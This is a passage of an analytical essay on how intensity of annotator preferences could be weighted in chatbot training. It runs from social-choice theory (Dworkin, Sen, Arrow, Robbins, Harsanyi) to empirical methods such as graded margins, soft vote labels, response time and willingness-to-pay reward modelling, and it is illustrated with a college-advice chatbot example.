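In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin also distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin called including their wishes a form of double counting, because each swimmer then benefits from somebody else's preference as well as his own. A utilitarian can reply that each admirer still counts only once, and that leaving out their sincere wishes would count them as less than one person. That reply is reasonable when the external preference is admiration, but much less attractive when the preference is contempt for another race or religion, which was Dworkin's main concern.

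An AI system can't exclude external preferences altogether. The Stanford chapter on aggregation calls them "nosy" preferences, and its examples include not wanting other people to see bomb-building instructions and not wanting AI systems to deceive users. Most principles in a constitution concern how the model should treat other people, so almost any preference about those principles is partly nosy.

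The chapter also retells Sen's puzzle about a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each may decide for himself whether to read it, Prude will choose nobody reading it over reading it himself, and Lewd will choose reading it himself over nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the collective preference is circular.

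Some invented intensities break the circle:

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prude reads it | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Prude must now read a book that he would have left alone. If the intensities were different, the book might go unread, which would override Lewd's choice about his own reading. Lewd can never end up with the book, because both men rank that outcome below Prude reading it. So adding up intensities always overrides one man's decision about what he reads. Individual rights would protect that decision only if they came before any counting of preferences, weighted or unweighted.

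### Utility monsters and fanatics

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. A consistent utilitarian would have to sacrifice everybody to the monster. The same logic applies to real people. Sen observes that someone who gets less enjoyment out of income, for example because of a disability, would receive a smaller share of it under utilitarianism. In both cases, resources go to whoever gets the most utility from each unit, and a person with great needs may get less utility from them than others do.

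A limit on how much anyone's preferences can count would keep a utility monster from outweighing everyone else, but it would also give less weight to a person who really does have an enormous amount at stake.

Fanatics are a more realistic worry. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare described a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would agree to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare later replied, as a utilitarian, that in the real world the victims' suffering would outweigh the fanatic's desire. That reply works only when the victims have a great deal to lose, so it fails for the twenty users who want the chatbot to preach their creed to everybody. The other eighty suffer only mild irritation, and the sum comes out in favour of preaching.

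A better reply is that wanting something badly isn't the same as benefiting from it. Poorer students who find out about the grant may be able to afford college. It is less clear how a believer benefits when a stranger who asked about application deadlines gets a sermon. If the point of weighting is to favor responses that do more good, the developer needs to know how much people benefit, and the strength of a desire is only a clue to that.

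### Weak preferences that come from deprivation

The clue can also mislead in the opposite direction because, as Sen points out, people may adjust to persistent deprivation. A destitute person, an exploited labourer or a housewife in a deeply unequal society may learn to want only what seems feasible and to take pleasure in small achievements, so that their desires no longer reflect the deprivation they still face.

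A student who gave up on college years ago may shrug at the Pell Grant. If 14 of the 20 poorer students had given up, and reported a stake of 1 instead of 10, the total in favour of mentioning it would fall from 200 to 74. That is less than the 80 on the other side, so intensity weights would leave the grant out, and would do so because the students had already lost hope. Equal-weight annotation at least gives a resigned person's vote its full weight. (It wouldn't have helped here, as the vote was 80 to 20 anyway, and a student who had completely given up might not bother to vote.)

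Sen proposes judging people's advantage by their resources, or by what they can do with them, instead of by their pleasures and desires. A developer could apply this by giving more weight to students who might qualify for the grant, whether or not they felt strongly about it. That would correct for both resignation and fanaticism, but it would replace the users' judgment of what matters to them with the developer's.

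### Robbins's doubt

The utilitarian argument treats the 10 from a poorer student and the 1 from a richer student as numbers on the same scale. In the 1930s many economists, partly influenced by Lionel Robbins, concluded that no such scale existed. Sen quotes a line from Robbins's 1938 article: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Robbins also recalled there the story of a Brahmin who heard Bentham's system explained and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but saw no scientific way to refute him.

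He didn't conclude that policy should ignore such comparisons. Mises Wire quotes the same article, in which he described his outlook as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations are mostly "morally revolting" when they fail to treat people as equal. In the opening lines of *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reprinted in 1997, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with other economists "very slender". He accepted equal capacity for satisfaction as a moral principle but denied that it was a scientific finding.

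Harsanyi is more optimistic in his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). If you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, you will probably consider which of your friends would enjoy it most, which means comparing utility gains between people. Harsanyi thought that the same psychological laws determine everyone's likes and dislikes, given their genes, upbringing and experience. Our estimates may be badly wrong, especially for people from very different backgrounds, but that does not make them meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends such comparisons, using an old proposal to measure happiness in the smallest increments that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, under this measure, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same improvement in their circumstances.

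Rough comparisons are often enough. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing exactly how to compare his feelings with theirs. A developer likewise doesn't need an exact comparison between richer and poorer students, because mentioning the grant remains the better choice unless one unit for a richer student is worth more than two and a half units for a poorer one.

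Harsanyi conceded that some comparisons may be impossible. He imagined a group who claim to greatly enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art, and saw no way for an outsider to tell whether they do or are deceiving themselves. He thought few political decisions depended on cases like this, but it seems too hopeful to assume the same of AI training. The grant is an ordinary matter of money and education, but people also disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion or joke about national heroes, and an outsider may find it very hard to judge how much these things matter to someone from another culture.

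### Why cardinal data doesn't escape Arrow's theorem

Measuring each person's intensities separately does not remove the need to compare them between people. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, helps to explain why. Arrow asked for a method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. The method should produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, and should rank one option above another if everybody does. The collective ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence, and no one person should be a dictator. Arrow proved that no method meets all these conditions.

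Arrow proved his impossibility theorem for preferences that rank options without measuring intensity. Sen proved in 1970 that adding intensities, in the form of cardinal utilities for every individual, does not remove the impossibility if those utilities cannot be compared between people.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains why the method can't use intensities even when the data include them. A person's utility scale has no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A developer could describe the same student with utilities of 10 and 0 for the two responses, or 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. The size of the gap is meaningful only in comparison with a third option, and independence rules out that comparison.

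The Borda count avoids Arrow's impossibility result by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. It measures how strongly a person prefers one response to another by counting the responses they rank between the two, which is why adding two rewordings of a response could change the winner in the previous section's worked example.

Comparisons between people offer another way out, and Roberts sets out which methods they allow.

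| What can be compared between people | Methods that meet Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with or without cardinal utilities | None |
| Gains and losses only | Weighted sums of utilities, or the plain sum if the method treats everyone alike |
| Levels of well-being only | Those that look at one person's level in each outcome, such as the worst-off person's |

Weighting by intensity requires comparing gains and losses between people, but not knowing whether a richer student is happier overall than a poorer one. A developer who can compare only gains and losses, and who wants to meet Arrow's conditions and treat everyone alike, has to add up utilities as Bentham did.

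### Giving everyone the same range

It is also possible to choose a common scale instead of discovering one. Range normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1:

$$u'(x) = \frac{u(x) - u_{\text{worst}}}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}}$$

Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 can reverse a result. Suppose one person gains 10 if a chatbot follows principle A instead of principle B, and two other people gain 4 each if it follows B. The raw totals are 10 for A and 8 for B, so A wins. After rescaling, each person gives 1 to the principle they prefer and 0 to the other, so B wins by 2 to 1.

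On a single question with two options, range normalisation always produces the same result as majority rule. Everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so an option's total is the number of people who prefer it. The grant again loses by 80 to 20. To preserve information about intensity, the developer has to measure it across many questions and rescale the whole set.

Suppose the developer of the college-advice chatbot also has to decide whether the chatbot should criticise draft essays bluntly, and that the stakes in the two questions can be added together.

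| | Each of the 80 richer students | Each of the 20 poorer students |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the grant question | 1 | 10 |
| Stake in the essay question | 9 | 10 |
| Range from worst to best outcome | 10 | 20 |
| Grant's share of the range | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The richer students now contribute 80 × 0.1 = 8 against mentioning the grant, and the poorer students contribute 20 × 0.5 = 10 in favour. Mentioning the grant still wins, but by much less than the 200 to 80 before rescaling, because the poorer students have more at stake overall and rescaling removes that difference.

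The result also depends on which questions are on the list. If the developer adds a third question on which each poorer student has a stake of 10 and the richer students have none, the grant's share of a poorer student's range falls to one third. The total in favour drops to 6.7 and the grant loses, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Range normalisation violates independence, as the Borda count does, and it gives whoever writes the list some control over the answers.

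Relative utilitarianism is economists' name for the rule that adds up utilities rescaled in this way. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it by adding one condition to a version of Harsanyi's axioms. The condition is that two gambles are equally good if two people disagree about which is better, their preferences are equally strong, and nobody else cares. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by probability. A preference has a strength of 0.2 if swapping one gamble for the other is worth as much to the person as a rise of 20 percentage points in the chance of their best outcome instead of their worst.

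Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the common scale is a value judgment, citing Robbins's view that such a postulate rests on ethics and not on science. The scale treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. The Brahmin, the untouchable and the utility monster each get a range of 1, which deals with Nozick's objection about the last of these. But a person to whom nothing matters much also gets a range of 1, so their trivial wishes count for as much as somebody else's urgent needs. Equal voice credits also treat people as equal by stipulation. Money could also serve as a common scale, though the rich would have more of it to offer.

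### What are annotators for?

How much these arguments matter depends on why annotators' judgments count at all. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle, providing evidence about some fact, and holding authority of their own over what the system should do. Coyne doesn't discuss intensity, but the distinction answers much of the question.

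OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, openly describes the first of these roles. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used agreement with their own judgments to help select annotators. When annotators stand in for a company, how much they personally care is irrelevant. The company may still want to give the medical prompt more weight than the spelling prompt, based on how much the company itself cares about each.

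When annotators are treated as evidence, whether strong preferences deserve more weight depends on the question being asked. In one of Coyne's examples, annotators judge whether a chatbot has stated the right dose of a medicine. An annotator may feel strongly about the answer and be wrong, so the developer should look for expertise and perhaps confidence. In another, they judge whether it is offensive to reproduce certain words from popular music, and the aim is to find out what a community thinks. Here Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of annotators who say yes instead of reducing it to a majority vote. The same reasoning seems to apply to intensity. A community in which 30 per cent of people find a word slightly distasteful has different standards from one in which 30 per cent find it degrading, and a developer who records only the percentage will miss the difference.

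Equal standing matters most when annotators serve as an authority. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions bind the developer because its members were chosen at random or represent the population. Coyne recommends this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Majority rule is a natural starting point for such a body, though Coyne thinks a minority's views may sometimes deserve extra weight. Equal budgets avoid a problem with raw intensity weights, which would give the most power to the members who react most strongly and so are hard to reconcile with representing everyone equally.

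The grant question could fall under any of these roles. A company that thinks students should hear about aid they might qualify for can instruct its annotators accordingly, without intensity weights. If it wants to know how much the information helps or harms its users, the strength of their preferences is part of the evidence. If it has promised to let users decide, it owes each of them an equal say.

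Coyne warns that a company may advertise one role for annotators while using them in another, so that they appear responsible for decisions the company still mostly controls. Intensity weights would give companies new ways to do this. A developer could truthfully announce that users had decided against mentioning the grant, without disclosing that the developer had chosen the third question on the list.

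## What do graded ratings and confidence-weighted labels measure?

The simplest way to find out how much annotators care is to ask them. Besides the choice itself, many developers already record how much better the chosen response is, how long the annotator took, or how many people agreed. Researchers have used all of these as signs of a strong preference, but they measure different things. A rating of "much better" can express the intensity of one person's preference, "very sure" expresses one person's certainty, and a vote count measures how many people agree, not how strongly they feel.

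### Margins

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early large-scale use of graded comparisons, for a family of openly released language models. Annotators picked the better of two responses and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. The lowest rating mixes intensity with certainty, because it applies both when an annotator sees that two responses differ only by a comma and when an annotator can't tell which of two treatments is safer.

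Ordinary training minimises a penalty, or loss, for each comparison. With σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ that depended on the annotator's grade:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In one version, the margin $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest rating. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Training has to widen the lead to 4 points to bring the loss back down to 0.31. The margin therefore trains the reward model on how far apart two scores should be, as well as which should be higher.

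Compared with training without a margin, the larger margins raised the reward model's agreement with annotators' choices only slightly, from 62.5 to 62.9 per cent overall. Agreement rose from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent on pairs where annotators had marked one response "significantly better", but fell from 54.5 to 54.3 per cent on the least distinct pairs. The margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta considered a possible problem for the reinforcement learning that follows.

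Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, carried the idea over to training without a separate reward model. They tested it by steering a small language model towards positive film reviews, and looked for the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and drift from the starting model. In three runs with different amounts of data, their method produced 100, 66 and 100 per cent of those trade-offs, and ordinary direct preference optimization produced the rest. The strength of each preference came from an automatic sentiment classifier, so the experiment shows that training can use such information, not that people can supply it. (In a further test on summaries, the offsets did come from human quality scores, and the method again did better on average.)

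In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) based the margin on how much more predictable one response was than the other, according to a language model. They call this difference preference intensity, though it doesn't measure anyone's preferences.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared several ways of using the same grades. Their annotators rated each response for helpfulness and then compared the two on a scale from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3). The researchers trained one reward model to predict the ratings and others to predict the comparisons. Besides the ordinary loss and the margin, they tried a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade:

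$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The grade then weights the comparison. The results below are from RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

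Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little if training makes full use of the grades. When they trained chatbots directly on the comparisons, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard test, each give or take about 3 points. The grades helped the reward model somewhat but made no clear difference to the chatbots' scores on that test.

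The choice of loss matters much more when annotators disagree. Suppose all 100 users of the college-advice chatbot grade their votes. The 80 richer students say that leaving out the grant is slightly better, and the 20 poorer students say that mentioning it is much better. Fitting scores to the pooled votes gives these results:

| Use of the grades | Lead for leaving the grant out |
|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1.39 |
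| Margins of 1 and 3 | 2.11 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0.29 |
| Weights of 1 and 10 | −0.92 |

Margins make things worse for the minority, even though its members get the larger margin, because there is a limit to how hard one comparison can pull on the scores. With equal weights, the poorer students, who are the minority, are losing and each pulls at 80 per cent of the maximum, so a margin can't add much. The richer students are winning and each pulls at only 20 per cent. Their small margin doubles that pull, because it requires a wider lead than they have. Margins are suitable for separating a typo from dangerous medical advice when everyone agrees about both, but they are a poor way to give a passionate minority more say.

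Multiplying the loss does help the minority, but the result then depends on the numbers the developer assigns to the words, and the words themselves don't determine which numbers are right. The grant wins only if "much better" counts for more than four times as much as "slightly better". Current practice varies. Khorasani and colleagues space their margins evenly by default, at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the grant would lose if a developer used those numbers as weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss with weights of 1, 3 and 10, under which the grant would win. That loss is adapted from an earlier reward model for which GPT-4o did the grading.

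*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, instead of numerical ratings. An annotator might say they prefer an accurate medical answer to a dangerous one more strongly than they prefer correct spelling to a typo. The score gap for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. These judgments seem easier to make than ratings on a scale, but they reveal only the order of one person's intensities, not whether one person's strong preference is stronger than another's.

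### Whose intensity does a grade record?

Graded comparisons come closest to measuring the intensity of one person's preference, but paid annotators mostly grade the quality of a response, not how much they would gain from it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. An annotator who will never apply for a grant can mark a response "much better" because its information would help a student who might. That grade may be a sensible estimate of the stakes for the student, but it depends on whether the annotator thinks of the student.

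Data cleaning can remove the strongest disagreements. Wang and colleagues collected three to five grades per pair, kept the three most similar and averaged them. They discarded a tenth of the tasks because even those three grades were too far apart, and left out another 22 per cent of their samples because the average rounded to zero. They reasoned that these samples reflected low confidence and would add noise.

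Suppose a panel of five has the same mix of students as the chatbot's users. Four richer students mark leaving out the grant as slightly better, and one poorer student marks mentioning it as much better. The cleaning keeps the three most similar grades, which all come from richer students, and drops the poorer student's answer, so the dataset records a mild, unanimous preference for leaving out the grant. The cleaning raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. That increase is welcome if the dissenters had misread the responses, but much less so if they had understood them.

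### Agreement is not strength

Some methods use the number of votes instead of asking for grades. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the usual verdict, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, with a soft label, an estimate of the share of people who prefer each response. If the two responses have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the label for the first is

$$\frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

The constant $c$, usually 1, stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme label. With $c = 1$, a vote of 101 to 9 becomes a label of 0.91, 14 to 9 becomes 0.60, and 15 to 14 becomes 0.52. Ordinary training would treat all three as equally clear wins.

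With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a small model trained with soft labels beat its own starting version 57.1 per cent of the time on one set of prompts, against 55.9 per cent for ordinary direct preference optimization, a difference within the margin of error. For a larger model the figures were 55.4 and 32.7 per cent, but the ordinary method had made that model worse than its starting version. Soft labels seem to help partly by preventing such overfitting.

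The votes in that experiment were scores on Reddit comments, meaning upvotes minus downvotes plus one. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes gets the same 11 as one with ten upvotes and no downvotes, so the score doesn't show the disagreement that a soft label should preserve. Cho and colleagues also ran the method on quality scores from GPT-4 instead of votes.

Soft labels don't measure intensity, even when they come from real head-to-head votes. An 80 to 20 vote for leaving out the grant gives that option a label of 0.79 and a fitted lead of 1.35, almost the same as with equal weights. This is better for the minority than recording only the majority's verdict, because the data still shows that a fifth of users disagreed. But it doesn't show how much the choice mattered to them.

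In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) treat agreement as the "strength of preference of the group as a whole". They had a language model judge each pair of responses ten times, as a stand-in for ten people, and set the margin at 1 if all the judgments matched and 0 if they split evenly. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of how many people would prefer each response rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at about 0.80. The method was therefore better at predicting how opinion divides, which is useful, but the test didn't measure how much anyone cared. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of representing minority views fairly.

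Suppose all 100 students mildly prefer that the chatbot put dates in bold, and each would gain half a unit from it. That puts 50 units at stake, while the grant puts 280 at stake, 80 on one side and 200 on the other. A margin based on agreement is 1 for bold dates and 0.6 for the grant, so the method treats the trivial preference as the stronger one.

Agreement still performs well on standard benchmarks. Kaufmann and colleagues compared three measures of preference strength on the MultiPref dataset, which was annotated by 227 crowdworkers. Their method ranks comparisons from strong to weak and trains the reward model to give stronger ones wider reward gaps. When they used agreement to measure strength, the score on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary method, and the model needed about 30 per cent fewer pairs to match the ordinary method's final score. When they used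 annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference, the gain was 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the small gain to noise in self-reports and the uneven numbers of slight and clear ratings.

A benchmark of this kind generally needs an agreed right answer to mark against, so it favours training on pairs that people agree about. It does not penalise a model for neglecting a minority with a good reason to disagree. Results on it therefore do not show that agreement measures intensity better than people's own reports do.

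The harm done by giving contested pairs less weight depends on what people disagree about. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *FGD-Align* that disagreements in two widely used datasets often come from length, format, vague prompts or taste. Giving less weight to those pairs does little harm. But disagreements also come from refusals to answer for safety reasons. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, and found more disagreement about moderately to quite harmful requests than about benign ones. One contested prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Some people have far more at stake than others in how a chatbot handles that question.

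### Response time

An annotator who answers quickly may have a strong preference, and developers can record response time without asking the annotator anything extra. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested response time. In simulations designed so that stronger preferences produced faster answers, their method matched ordinary training while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. On MultiPref, response time did poorly. They suspect that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the link between speed and strength.

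Raw times also depend on reading speed and on the length of the responses. To correct for this, Kaufmann and colleagues rank each annotator's times only against that annotator's other times, or against times for texts of similar length. But even if this removed both effects completely, the times would still measure how easy the choice was for one person. Weighting by them would therefore give the typo more weight than the patient's choice of treatment, just as weighting by confidence would.

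### Reliable annotators and agreeable ones

A developer can also give less weight to all the labels from annotators who seem unreliable. This makes sense for annotators who click at random, but they are hard to identify without also penalising people who hold unusual views.

Pan and colleagues measure an annotator's reliability by how close their answers are to the group's. Their method starts from the median answer, gives annotators less weight the further they are from it, and recalculates until the consensus settles. Annotators beyond a cut-off get zero weight. On the panel of five students, the poorer student would get no weight at this stage, because the other four agree exactly. A later stage brings all the answers back in, weighted by how close each is to the consensus. When a panel is evenly split, the training target is a probability near 50 per cent for each response, so the chatbot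 doesn't learn a strong preference either way. This prevents a bare majority from overriding a large minority, but it doesn't account for who has more to lose.

Another approach is to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves. According to the abstract of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts the average rating by over 13 points out of 100, but the body of the paper supports a weaker claim.

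The analysis used the 150 prompts and 100 raters from PluriHarms. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing either group would shift the overall average by only about half that difference.

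To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 changes, close to the 18.6 per cent in the abstract, but only the 17 resulted from filtering out the inconsistent raters.

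It is also doubtful whether this measure identifies unreliable raters. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests of very different severity. A rater who considers anything about self-harm dangerous will give similar ratings throughout that theme and look consistent. One who distinguishes requests for safety advice from requests for instructions will look less consistent, even if they thought harder. Filtering could therefore make a chatbot stricter by removing people who judge case by case. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve reward models.

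The paper's evidence from repeated questions is more convincing. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded one. Ratings this erratic can't support fine distinctions of intensity. The paper recommends showing annotators 5 to 8 per cent of their items twice, and estimates that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This test compares annotators only with themselves, so it doesn't penalise anyone for being in a minority.

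### People use scales differently

Two people can each rate consistently and still mean different things by "much better". Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared how high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used rating scales. The East Asian students chose the midpoint more often, and the Americans chose the extremes more often. The differences were small and did not alter the study's comparisons of average ratings between countries, but intensity weights would depend directly on how often people choose the extremes.

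Confidence also varies between people. In *Highly Confident but Wrong*, Lundeberg and colleagues (1994) asked psychology students how sure they were of their exam answers. Both men and women were overconfident, and undergraduate men were especially overconfident when their answers were wrong.

A modest difference in how people use a rating scale can decide a close vote. Suppose 55 people prefer one principle, 45 prefer another, and all of them care equally. If the 55 say "better" (weight 2) and the 45 say "much better" (weight 3), the totals are 110 and 135. The smaller group wins because its members give higher ratings for the same strength of preference.

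Groups can differ in their ratings for reasons other than how they use the scale. A high harm rating might come from a habit of choosing high numbers, or from having been a target of abuse. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones, though traits of this kind explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that people may be answering different questions, since "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

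Ranking each person's grades only against their other grades, as Kaufmann and colleagues do for stated strength, removes differences in grading style, but also real differences in how much people have at stake overall. Giving everyone the same range of utility has the same drawback.

### When confidence is the right weight

Confidence is a good basis for weights when a question has a correct answer and annotators know how likely they are to be right. Suppose several annotators independently judge which of two responses gives the right dose of a medicine, and neither response is more likely to be right at the outset. If an annotator is right with probability $p$, the best weight for their vote is

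$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This follows from multiplying the odds that each vote contributes. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so one expert outweighs five people who are little better than guessing.

The formula requires actual accuracy, for which stated confidence is only a substitute. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat paired people who had answered the same questions separately and took the more confident person's answer. This was usually more accurate than even the better member of the pair. But on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was more likely to be wrong, so the rule lowered accuracy. A developer can guard against this by including some questions with known answers and basing the weights on how well each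 annotator does on them.

When people want different things, there is no correct answer, so their confidence can't show who is right. If the richer students are 90 per cent sure of what they want, and the poorer students, who know less about financial aid, are only 60 per cent sure, weighting by those percentages changes the 80 to 20 vote to 72 to 12. The lead for leaving out the grant grows from 1.39 to 1.79 in log-odds. The poorer students lose influence because they lack information that the chatbot could have given them.

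Many questions involve both a matter of fact and a conflict of interest. Whether a student qualifies for the Pell Grant is a matter of fact, and a developer should trust the annotators who know the rules. Whether the other users should have to read about the grant is a conflict of interest, and how sure annotators are of their answers has no bearing on how much each side stands to gain or lose. A developer who wants to use both certainty and stakes should ask about them separately, because a developer can't tell a doubtful annotator from an indifferent one using a single scale that runs from "unsure" to "significantly better".

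## Can willingness to pay measure intensity without favouring the rich?

Economists often measure how much people want something by the most they would pay for it, because $10 is ten times as much as $1, while nobody can say how many times better "much better" is than "slightly better". Whitfill and Slocum have applied this method to chatbot training. It works fairly well when all the payments express one person's priorities, but when a developer adds up payments from many people, the total also reflects how much money each of them has.

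### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum turned to money because of their theorem that no training method can always find the best model from ordinal comparisons. The theorem does not establish how often ordinary training goes wrong in practice, but they also tracked 100 comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training improved answers to some prompts at the expense of others, and nothing in the data indicated which ones mattered more.

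### Training on payments

In their alternative, an annotator picks the better response and names the most they would pay, $w$, to get it instead of the worse one. Training then minimises the squared error

$$L = (r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w)^2$$

If an annotator would pay $0.10 to correct a typo and $20 to replace dangerous medical advice, the loss is lowest when the scores are 0.1 apart for the typo pair and 20 apart for the medical pair. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores apart in both pairs with no target gap, though the push weakens as the gap grows.

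Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the fitted scores always selects the best available model if there is enough data of this kind, the data covers every prompt and every pair of responses, and the payments are accurate. The proof also assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person however many they have already spent. That seems reasonable for the small sums involved in improving a chatbot's answer.

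To try this out, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected over 25,000 judgments on conversations from two public datasets. The labellers reported that naming a price made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer. The prices look sensible in the examples they print. One labeller valued a list of common data structures at 6.34 more than a response containing only the error code "#NAME?". A more formal and informative definition of the nuclear family was worth only 0.13 more than a chattier one.

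### Three experiments

The first experiment tested whether payments for individual answers predict which model a person prefers overall. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge them as wholes. Training on payments favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, against 83.29 per cent for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods chose different models, the figures were 91.67 and 33.33 per cent. (They add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent. Leaving out the 12 ties that this implies, payments were right 32 times and comparisons 4 times.)

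This is the best evidence in the paper, because it checks the result against what people preferred. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference. Labellers who have just priced three improvements can also add up the prices before choosing a model, which nobody could do for the thousands of prompts on which real models differ.

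In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators. One chatbot learned from the exact difference between the reward model's scores for two responses, and another learned only from which score was higher. The chatbot that learned from the differences received 50 per cent more reward on average, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. Most of its advantage came from pairs with a large difference in score. Like Amini and colleagues' result with a sentiment classifier, this result shows what perfect measurements of intensity could achieve, but human payments are much noisier.

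In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a small chatbot on the real payments and another on the same labellers' choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rated how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
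| Same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

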